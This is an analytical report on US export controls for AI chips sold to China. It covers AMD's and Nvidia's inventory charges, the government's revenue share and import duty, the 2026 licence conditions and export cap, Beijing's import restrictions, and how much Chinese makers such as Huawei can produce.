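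AMD probably stopped publishing the figure because it had become too small to matter to investors. Sales of $100 million would have been 1% of first-quarter revenue, and total revenue had reached $13.4 billion by the third quarter. *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026) attributes the data-centre division's growth to server processors and the new MI450 accelerators, and gives no figure for China.

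AMD could also absorb a similar charge more easily now. The 2025 charge was larger than what the data-centre division would otherwise have earned that quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 the division made an operating profit of $2.9 billion, which an $800 million charge would have reduced by 28%.

But a future charge could be a different size. In its filing for the second quarter of 2026, AMD reported that its unconditional commitments had grown to $30.3 billion. It also warned that new export controls could leave it with inventory it cannot sell, and that even products below the current thresholds might need a licence. AMD's potential loss depends on the share of its stock and orders set aside for restricted customers, which it does not publish. That share is probably small, because most of its new accelerators are for American companies such as OpenAI and Meta.

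### Nvidia's larger charge and Intel's missing one

After the notice of 9 April 2025, Nvidia first expected a charge of about $5.5 billion for H20 chips it could no longer sell, NBC Miami reported. The final charge was $4.5 billion because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. Its financial quarter ended on 27 April, so it included both the charge and $4.6 billion of H20 sales made before the restriction.

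In proportion to revenue, the two companies' charges were almost identical:

| | AMD, MI308 | Nvidia, H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory charge | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Revenue in the same quarter | $7.7 billion | $44.1 billion |
| Charge as a share of revenue | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Adjusted gross margin | 43% | 61% |
| The same margin without the charge | 54% | 71% |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.1 billion | Profit of $21.6 billion |

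The last row shows why a similar restriction can hurt a smaller rival more. Nvidia was so profitable that even after a write-down equal to a tenth of its revenue, its operating profit was almost half of revenue. AMD's operating margin would have been only about 9% without the charge, so losing the same proportion of revenue wiped out its operating profit. AMD's margin was thin partly because it was writing off the cost of past acquisitions, which uses no cash. Its adjusted operating income was still $897 million.

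Nvidia lost more sales than AMD because it had been selling more in China. It could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the last weeks of the April quarter and estimated that it would lose another $8.0 billion in sales in the next one. Revenue in that quarter was $46.7 billion, so the $8.0 billion was about 15% of what revenue would otherwise have been. The same calculation for AMD, using the reported loss of $700 million in sales, gives 8%.

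The two companies also recovered differently. Nvidia reversed $180 million of its charge in the quarter to July 2025, only 4% of the total, after selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. Stock made for one country can therefore be sold elsewhere, though in this case it was a small part of what Nvidia had expected to sell. Nvidia received licences for China in August, yet its H20 sales in the quarter to October were only about $50 million. AMD did better despite being much smaller, with $390 million in the following months, but neither company returned to its earlier level of business. Even with licences from Washington, they still needed Chinese customers who were willing and allowed to buy.

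Intel, which had much less to lose, does not appear to have reported a separate charge for the Chinese versions of Gaudi 3. In October 2024 it said that worldwide Gaudi sales would miss its $500 million target for the year, so even losing all of its Chinese Gaudi sales would have been hard to see in accounts with more than $50 billion of annual revenue. The engineering work on chips it could not sell freely may have cost Intel more than the lost sales, but it does not report that cost either.

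### Share prices on announcement days

Share prices offer a quicker, cruder measure of what investors expect a restriction to cost. They also bear on whether limits on Nvidia help its rivals. If investors had thought so, AMD's shares should have held up, or risen, when the government restricted Nvidia's chips. On the main announcement days the closing prices moved as follows:

| Trading day | News | AMD | Nvidia |
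|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2022 | The first licence requirements become public | Down 3% | Down 8% |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS tightens the thresholds | Down 1% | Down 5% |
| 16 April 2025 | The MI308 and H20 need a licence | Down 7% | Down 7% |
| 15 July 2025 | The companies expect licences for both chips | Up 6% | Up 4% |

AMD's shares fell on all three days of bad news. In 2022 and 2023 they fell much less than Nvidia's, which is consistent with how few sales AMD then had at risk. After the first letters, Nvidia warned that $400 million of that quarter's sales were at risk, while AMD expected no material effect. By April 2025 AMD had its own product for the Chinese market, and its shares fell as far as Nvidia's.

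This is weak evidence against the idea that AMD gains when Nvidia loses a market. The government restricted both companies on the same days, so any hope that Nvidia's customers would turn to AMD was mixed with the damage to AMD's own sales. A rule that restricted only Nvidia would allow a cleaner comparison. The smaller falls of 2022 and 2023 could include some expected benefit, but AMD's small exposure explains them just as well.

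The fall in AMD's market value in April 2025 was also far larger than the charge. AMD had about 1.6 billion shares, worth roughly $95 each the day before, so a 7% fall removed about $11 billion. The Nasdaq index fell 3% that day amid wider worries about tariffs. If AMD would have fallen 3% anyway, its own news accounts for roughly $6 billion or $7 billion of the loss, about eight times the maximum charge. Investors seem to have priced in several years of lost Chinese business. They may also have thought Washington more likely to restrict other products, but one day's trading is not enough to show how much each fear contributed.

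### Studies of US suppliers

The most detailed study of what export controls cost American suppliers is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues. It uses data on supply relationships to find US companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List, and compares them with suppliers that the listings had not affected.

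The paper estimates that affected suppliers' shares returned about 2.5% less in the 20 days around an announcement than they normally would have, given how the rest of the market moved. This gap is called an abnormal return. The average company lost $857 million in market value and the total loss was $130 billion, which implies about 150 affected suppliers worth an average of some $34 billion each. Bank lending to these companies, their profitability and their employment also fell.

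The study found that suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those BIS had not listed. It found no evidence that the suppliers made up for this by building new supply chains at home or in friendly countries. For the second-supplier argument, this suggests that a company shut out of part of the Chinese market does not automatically find replacement buyers.

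AMD's position in 2025 differed from that of the suppliers in the study. A listing cuts a supplier off from one customer, but the supplier may still sell the same product to that customer's competitors. The April 2025 letters closed all of China to a product designed for that market. The companies in the study also came from many industries, and most faced much weaker demand than AI chipmakers do now. The $130 billion measures a change in investors' expectations, not money the suppliers later lost.

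*Decoupling Risks* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which American semiconductor companies lose the Chinese market completely. It estimates that in the first year they would lose about $77 billion of sales and their research spending would fall by about $14 billion, or 24%. The report was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies.

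The estimated $14 billion cut in research is 18% of the lost sales, close to the share of revenue that the American chip industry as a whole spends on research. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that companies cut research in proportion to revenue. That may be reasonable for a whole industry over many years, but AMD increased its research spending when it lost its MI308 sales to China. It spent $1.73 billion in the first quarter of 2025, $1.89 billion in the second, when it took the charge, and $2.14 billion in the third, when it sold no MI308s to China. In the first half of 2026 it spent 36% more than a year earlier.

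AMD might have spent even more if it had kept its Chinese revenue, and we can't rule that out from its accounts. But it was losing Chinese sales while demand for accelerators elsewhere was growing fast. When factory capacity is scarce, a chipmaker that stops ordering chips for China can, after some months, use that capacity to supply other customers. The loss is then mostly the stock already made and the sales missed during the changeover. In a weak market, the capacity would stand idle or go to a competitor, and the lost revenue would be much closer to the think tank's estimate.

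## The terms on which chips may be sold to China

In April 2025 the US government stopped letting Nvidia and AMD sell their slowed-down chips to China without a licence. Four months later it began granting licences for them, expecting a share of the revenue in return. In January 2026 it opened the way to licences for much faster chips, in return for a larger share and with a long list of conditions. A chipmaker has to weigh these terms to judge whether a Chinese order is worth taking, and several are harder on a small vendor than on Nvidia.

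### The government's share

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 in China, and said he had first asked for 20%. Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected the 15% but had issued no regulation requiring it. A company could therefore hold a licence without knowing when it should pay or under what law. Fortune (2025) quoted Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, defending the sales: "Every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy." In December AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that her company was ready to pay.

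Trump extended the idea to the H200 and similar chips on 8 December 2025 and raised the share, writing in a post quoted by ArcaMax that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America". On 14 January 2026 he turned this into an import duty by proclaiming a 25% tariff on chips like the H200 and the MI325X when they enter the United States. The proclamation exempts imports that help build up the American technology supply chain, so the duty does not apply to chips for American data centres.

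An import duty can tax sales to China because the export rule of the same week stops vendors from shipping the chips there directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. According to the law firm Covington (2026), BIS offers its milder review only for chips exported from the United States after a laboratory test there. The vendor therefore has to import the chips, and presumably pay the duty, before exporting them to China.

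The duty applies only to chips within two narrow brackets, one that fits the H200 and one that fits the MI325X. The H20 and the MI308 are far too slow for either. Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300X are faster, but their memory bandwidth is too low. The H100 meets the first bracket's requirement for arithmetic speed, but its bandwidth is 3,350 GB/s and the bracket starts at 4,500. The MI300X matches the MI325X in arithmetic speed, but its bandwidth is 5,300 GB/s and the second bracket starts at 5,800. Both chips are below the limits for case-by-case review, so a vendor could in principle export them without owing this duty.

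### What the companies paid

Neither company's published results show how much it paid under the 15% arrangement, but their licensed sales were small, which limits how much they could have paid. The H20 sales figures in the table come from Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's accounts, and the MI308 figures come from AMD's own results and forecast.

| Payment | Sales it could apply to | Most it could have raised |
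|---|---|---|
| 15% on the H20 | About $50 million to October 2025 | $7.5 million |
| 15% on the MI308 | About $390 million in Q4 2025 | $58.5 million |
| 15% on the MI308 | About $100 million forecast for Q1 2026 | $15 million |
| 25% duty on the H200 | Under $890 million in the quarter to July 2026 | About $220 million |
| 25% duty on the H200 | $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026 | About $600 million |

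Even the small sum could matter to AMD. Excluding the write-down, its margin on fourth-quarter MI308 sales was only about 18%. If AMD paid the 15% and recorded it as a cost of those sales, the margin would have been 33% without the payment. AMD has not confirmed this.

The import duty is a more certain cost. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia said it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. Licensed sales of its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, were less than 1% of data-centre revenue that quarter. They rose to $2.4 billion the following quarter, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The table assumes that importers declared the chips at their final sale price. If they declared what Nvidia pays its manufacturers, the duty was a fraction of these amounts.

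A vendor that absorbs the duty loses a larger share of its profit if its margin is lower. A duty of 25% of the sale price takes a third of Nvidia's gross profit, given its gross margin of 75%, and 45% of AMD's, given its margin of 55%. Charging the duty on the manufacturing cost instead would reduce these shares to about 8% and 20%, leaving the same gap of 12 percentage points. These margins are company-wide, and neither company publishes one for the H200 or the MI325X.

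### The conditions of January 2026

An application gets case-by-case review only if the chip is below the limits on speed and memory bandwidth and the exporter certifies a series of facts with supporting data. If the exporter neither supplies the certificate nor commits to supplying it before export, officials apply a presumption of denial. They can still refuse an application that meets every condition.

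The chips must be shipped from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped directly from Taiwan or resold from third countries, and for the overseas data centres of companies headquartered in China. A company such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, therefore has a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia, even though the policy is concerned with computing power in China.

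The product must also have been on sale in the United States when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule. BIS states this in the rule's summary, but the certifications it added to the regulation cover only the number of units shipped to American customers. A vendor with a newer chip below the limits might argue that the chip qualifies once it has American sales, but this would be risky because BIS decides each case at its discretion.

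The exporter must also show that the Chinese order will not delay any American customer's existing or new order beyond normal lead times. This applies to all of the exporter's advanced chips, not just the model going to China. For AMD, that seems to include server processors, which TSMC also makes on advanced processes, so a shortage of processors could prevent an accelerator sale to China.

The exporter must also certify that production for China will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise be used for chips of a similar or more advanced generation for American users. BIS gives no method for measuring this. TSMC makes the H200 on a process closely related to the one for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so while American customers are waiting for Blackwell, officials could question almost any new wafer of H200s. Finished stock is easier to certify, but a vendor that builds up stock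 before it has a licence risks another inventory charge.

Before each export, an independent laboratory must confirm the chip's speed, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. It can test a sample it chooses from the batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use a disqualified laboratory lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

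The most demanding paperwork concerns the customer. The exporter must confirm that no military user or company on the Entity List will receive the chips or use them remotely, and must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its clients. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also list the intended remote users from China and seven other countries. The buyer needs BIS's approval to share the weights of models trained on the chips with users not named in the licence. A company that wants H200s for its own models can meet these terms more easily than a public cloud provider with thousands of Chinese clients, which would have to name those clients to the American government.

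### How the cap favours the market leader

BIS also limits how many chips a vendor may send. For each product:

Maximum exports to China and Macau = 50% of shipments for use in the United States

The regulation measures both sides in total processing performance (TPP), but since they concern the same chip, the result is the same as counting units. The American total runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. Take two invented vendors, each selling a chip for an assumed $25,000:

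| Illustration | Larger vendor | Smaller vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Units shipped for use in the US | 400,000 | 30,000 |
| Maximum units for China and Macau | 200,000 | 15,000 |
| Maximum Chinese revenue | $5 billion | $375 million |

The cap allows both vendors the same proportion of their American sales, so it preserves whatever lead one of them has at home. A vendor that is weak in America cannot make up for it by doing unusually well in China. If a Chinese cloud company wanted 50,000 accelerators and preferred the smaller vendor's, that vendor could supply fewer than a third of them, while its rival could fill the whole order and have 150,000 units left. Before the 2025 letters, AMD could sell as many MI308s in China as customers would buy.

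The cap is also difficult to raise. The smaller vendor may export one more chip for every two it sells to American customers, but the rule covers older products, and most of those customers have moved on to faster ones. AMD began shipping the MI325X in late 2024 and launched its successor about half a year later, so it had little time to build American sales. The MI300X is a separate product with its own cap, and AMD sold it for longer. AMD does not publish unit shipments for either chip, so outsiders cannot calculate its caps.

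A chip made only for China starts with an export allowance of zero. For each one it exported, the vendor would have to sell two in the United States, probably at a steep discount.

### Why AMD could still sell the MI308

AMD therefore cannot have relied on the January rule for its MI308 sales, and most of the sales it has disclosed came before the rule. The April 2025 letter requires a licence for the MI308, and BIS can set its own terms for each licence it grants. Su said in November 2025 that AMD had received some of these licences. The Next Platform's *AMD Finally Makes More Money On GPUs Than CPUs In A Quarter* attributes the fourth-quarter sales to approved licences.

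BIS licences normally run for four years, so AMD could keep using a 2025 licence as long as it covered the customer and enough chips. The sales AMD forecast for early 2026 were most likely based on such licences, though the licences are not public. It is less clear whether BIS would grant new ones on the same basis. Under the January rule, listed chips that do not meet its conditions still face a presumption of denial, but BIS did not explain how it would treat a chip that needs a licence only because of a letter.

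### Objections and the administration's replies

The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state, and the Supreme Court has applied the ban strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the amount depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the use of the port. A payment of 15% of revenue from exported chips looks similar to that charge. The Export Control Reform Act separately bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. In August 2025 the White House press secretary told reporters that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the payment.

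The government could argue that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay voluntarily, although they needed the licences. Its position on the 25% duty is stronger, because the Constitution allows import duties and the president imposed this one under a trade law that covers imports. A challenger could still argue that the duty works much like an export tax, because it exempts a chip that stays in an American data centre but not the same chip on its way to China. The companies with the clearest right to sue have good reason not to, because they depend on the government for licences.

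Other critics object to putting a price on national security at all. A payment to the Treasury would not remove any dangerous advantage the H20 gave the Chinese military, and without such an advantage there was little reason to require a licence. Trump answered that the H20 was obsolete. A more careful defence would be that a government may accept a small risk for a sufficient benefit. That benefit would have to be larger than the payments, which even at their ceiling come to less than $1 billion over more than a year. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick claimed such a benefit, arguing that selling China some American chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

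The revenue is also too small to be a likely reason for officials to approve licences. However, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

The objection with the most support in Congress is that the sales add to China's computing power. At a hearing in January 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips without limits, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). A week later his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for certain chips, Roll Call (2026) reported. The Office of Congressman Gregory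 Meeks announced that he and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, had demanded the Commerce Department's records on the planned sales, citing the chips' military uses.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill. ArcaMax reported that he endorsed a post arguing that it would limit the president's ability to position the United States against China. The Bureau of Industry and Security responds by pointing to the conditions, which it describes as a way to ensure that China's advanced computing does not exceed America's. The 50% cap supports that claim only in part, because it compares one product at a time and leaves out Chinese-made chips, earlier imports and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. However, American customers can also buy the newer chips that the rule excludes, so their lead in American-made hardware should be much greater than two to one.

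### Licences granted in 2026

The US government granted Nvidia licences for the H200 from February 2026. It normally keeps licence records confidential, but the 2018 act lets certain committee chairmen obtain and release them. Mast did so in November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), which gives the figures for four buyers:

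| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All other buyers | About 607,000 |
| Total | About 879,000 |

BIS approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips requested. It did not necessarily refuse the rest, because some applications may have been pending and several sellers may have applied to supply the same customer. If the 50% cap had applied to all 3.4 million, the vendors would have needed to sell 6.8 million units of the same models in the United States. If every approved chip were an H200, their combined computing power would be about 13.9 billion TPP, nearly 18 times the quota of 790 million that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given many countries.

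All four named buyers are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Being on the list does not by itself prohibit a sale. The January rule uses a different test, excluding military users as the export regulations define them. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

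The committee's headline total combines the two vendors, so it does not show how many of the approved chips were AMD's. AMD reported no MI325X sales to China in its results for the first half of 2026. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Reuters reported. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

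If each chip sold for $25,000, the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales in the quarter to October would represent about 96,000 chips, or 11% of the number approved. But Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. If the $2.4 billion covered all of those chips, the average price would be only $4,000. Unless the 600,000 estimate is far too high, Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as licensed sales.

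Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Earlier in the year Nvidia had taken a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and purchase commitments, even though the US government had begun granting it licences in February.

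## Who supplies China when US vendors cannot

An American licence lets a chipmaker export accelerators from the United States, but the Chinese government decides separately whether they may enter China (EconoTimes, *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*, 2026). Since the summer of 2025, the Chinese government has often been stricter than the American one. Huawei and a dozen smaller Chinese makers have taken over much of the business that American vendors lost, but they still struggle to make enough chips.

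### Beijing's restrictions on American chips

China began to discourage purchases of the H20 within weeks of Washington deciding to let Nvidia sell it again. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called security risks in the chip. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August Bloomberg reported that officials had sent Chinese companies notices advising against the H20, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to stay under the April 2025 bandwidth limits.

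China did not publish most of these instructions, so outsiders know them only through reporters' sources. On 5 November 2025 Reuters, citing sources, reported the broadest one, an order that new data centres with state funding use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The rule applies to AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia, so a state-funded buyer cannot comply by switching to another American vendor. It does not cover privately funded data centres, which may explain how AMD still sold $390 million of MI308s to China that quarter.

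China treated the faster H200 with the same suspicion. When BIS eased its review policy in January 2026, White House adviser David Sacks had already described China as "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Reuters reported that week that Chinese customs officers had told agents H200s could not enter the country, and that officials had told companies to buy them only when necessary. Later in January, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand for the big internet companies, but hardly any arrived in the following months.

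The Chinese government relaxed its position slightly in July. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reports that it planned to let Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI laboratory DeepSeek buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s if they could explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts told Feng that Beijing wanted to relieve a shortage of chips for training the most advanced models while Chinese makers developed their own. Companies had to state how many chips they wanted and why, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, less than a quarter of the 879,000 chips that BIS had approved, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

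ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August, according to a Financial Times report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators wanted the companies to keep the rest of their purchases outside the mainland, and said they could ship them to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. The 600,000 undelivered H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The entries in US licence records released that month are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

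Prices suggest that the restrictions, rather than a lack of interest, are causing the shortage. By the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price of a year earlier, AsiaOne reported. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. These are asking prices from one source, but a Chinese university also accepted a high price in October, when it chose a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes.

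Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Who took Nvidia's share

The most widely quoted market shares come from IDC, a market research firm that counts the accelerators each vendor ships in China. It put the 2024 market at about 2.7 million chips, with some 820,000 from Chinese makers. Reuters reported that IDC counted about 4 million in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia, 812,000 from Huawei and 160,000 from AMD. According to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000.

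| IDC's count of units | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At most 70% | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | About 23% | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | Not available | 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | Not available | 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | Not available | 3% | 4% |
| Hygon | Not available | 2% | 3% |
| AMD | Not available | 4% | Not available |
| All Chinese makers | 30% | 41% | 47% to 66% |

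The last figure is a range because the vendors TechNode names account for only 81% of the market. Other Chinese makers supplied most of the remaining 19%, which must also include AMD's share. AMD's share cannot have been large. Chips other than GPUs, a class that Chinese makers dominate, totaled 1.016 million units, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). IDC's figures imply a total market of about 2 million units, so roughly 980,000 were GPUs. Subtracting Nvidia's 678,000 leaves about 300,000 for AMD and all the Chinese GPU makers together.

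Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year before. Huawei's shipments rose by up to 270,000, making up for at most about half of the drop. Smaller Chinese makers supplied the rest, and nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than before. AMD sold more accelerators in China than Cambricon did in 2025, so it was already an alternative to Nvidia there. But when Nvidia lost ground, Chinese buyers turned mainly to suppliers that neither the US nor the Chinese government could cut off.

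A unit count gives a modest inference card the same weight as an H200. IDC does not specify which products it counts in Nvidia's share or whether they include the banned B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures. Few of the 678,000 units can have been licensed H200s, since the head of BIS still described deliveries as very small in July. Many were probably graphics cards that need no licence.

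Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia at 66% of the market in 2024 and expected its share to shrink to 8%, far below what IDC then counted. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts Chinese makers at about half the market, as IDC does. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) predicted that those two companies would dominate sales for AI servers, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* forecast an even larger shift. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in October 2025 that the company's share had fallen from 95% to zero, presumably counting only its most advanced chips.

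Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips remains strong. In the autumn of 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). These graphics cards cost about $11,700 each and are slow enough to meet the US limits. The three companies ordered more cards than all Chinese buyers had received from all vendors in the first half of the year. Stan (2026) wrote in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. The companies may have asked for more than they need because they expect to get only a fraction. They also need their own government's approval to import Nvidia chips that comply with the US rules,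 according to 劉's *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (2026).

The Chinese makers' revenue is growing fast, but most of them are still small companies. Huawei does not publish results for its Ascend chips. The Financial Times put their sales at about $7.5 billion in 2025 and reported that Huawei expected $12 billion in 2026. The other figures come from company accounts and forecasts:

| Company | 2024 revenue (billion yuan) | 2025 revenue (billion yuan) | Main products |
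|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | 9.2 | 9.5 in the first nine months | Server processors and accelerators |
| Cambricon | 1.2 | 6.0 to 7.0, forecast | Accelerators |
| MetaX | 0.7 | 1.6 to 1.7, forecast | GPUs |
| Moore Threads | 0.4 | 1.5, forecast | GPUs for AI and graphics |

Cambricon forecast revenue of roughly $0.9 billion for 2025. AMD's reported loss of MI308 sales that year was almost twice as much, at $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion. Huawei's AI chip business is much larger, but if IDC's count of its shipments is right, it earned only about $9,200 per chip.

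### What limits Chinese production

The US restricts China's chipmakers as well as its chip buyers. Huawei designed its first Ascend chips to be made by TSMC, which stopped supplying the company in September 2020 because of the US rule on foreign-made chips. Hygon has been on the Entity List since 2019, Cambricon since December 2022 and Moore Threads since October 2023, and the listings also ended these designers' access to TSMC. Alibaba's and Baidu's chip units were not listed, but in November 2024 TSMC told Chinese customers that it would stop making their AI chips on its advanced processes. Two months later, BIS tightened the rules for all such orders.

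Most of these companies now depend on SMIC, a partly state-owned manufacturer in Shanghai. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, because the Dutch government has never allowed their maker, ASML, to ship them to China. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend chips on a 7-nanometre process with older machines, which need more steps for each layer, creating more chances for defects. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of the latest Ascend chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier.

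Huawei would need roughly 50,000 wafers a year, or about 4,200 a month, to make 600,000 Ascend 910C chips. Each chip combines two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and a standard wafer holds about 80 such dies. If 40% work, one wafer yields 32 good dies, enough for 16 chips. If a quarter of these chips fail when Huawei joins the dies and memory together, 12 are left. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month on this process by the end of 2025. Even if SMIC reached only half that capacity and also had to make phone processors, it should have had enough wafers for several hundred thousand Ascend chips a year.

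Besides SMIC's output, Huawei had a large stock of dies it had obtained from TSMC through an intermediary. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered dies from TSMC that matched one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. The research firm TechInsights took apart a 910B in 2024 and found a TSMC die inside. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Officials told Allen that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, enough for about 750,000 finished 910Cs after packaging losses. The research firm SemiAnalysis later put the number at 2.9 million.

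This stock makes the market shares harder to interpret. IDC counts every Ascend as a Chinese chip, but a large share of those Huawei sold in 2025 probably contained Taiwanese silicon, and some sold in 2026 may have too. Part of Huawei's growth therefore came from getting around the controls and is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

Memory may be the tighter limit. Chinese buyers stocked up on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US restricted its sale in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that they had 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. A 910C uses eight stacks, so they had enough for 1.6 million chips. Once that stock runs out, the main source is CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that SemiAnalysis expected to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

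Huawei has since begun using memory of its own design. Its Ascend 950PR, announced for early 2026, reads this memory at 1,600 GB/s, a third of the H200's speed. Huawei markets the chip for the stage of inference in which a model processes a long prompt, because that stage depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. A version with faster memory was due at the end of 2026.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. By total processing performance (TPP), a 910C comes to about 12,500, or 79% of an H200. The single-die 910B has about half of that, or 39%, and the 950PR is in between, at 51%. Where an estimate mixes several models, the table gives the range from all 910Bs to all 910Cs:

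| Estimate | Ascend chips | H200 equivalents by TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, for 2025 | At most 200,000 | At most 160,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, for 2025 | 805,000 | 310,000 to 640,000 |
| IDC, shipments in 2025 | 812,000 | 320,000 to 640,000 |
| Bloomberg, planned 910Cs for 2026 | 600,000 | 470,000 |
| IDC, shipments in the first half of 2026 | 572,000 | 220,000 to 450,000 |

Kessler's estimate, given to Congress in June 2025, is a quarter of the other two for that year. He may have meant only what SMIC could make, excluding the TSMC dies. If he meant all of Huawei's output, his estimate was far too low, and American officials were judging the H20 decision with a poor understanding of the competition.

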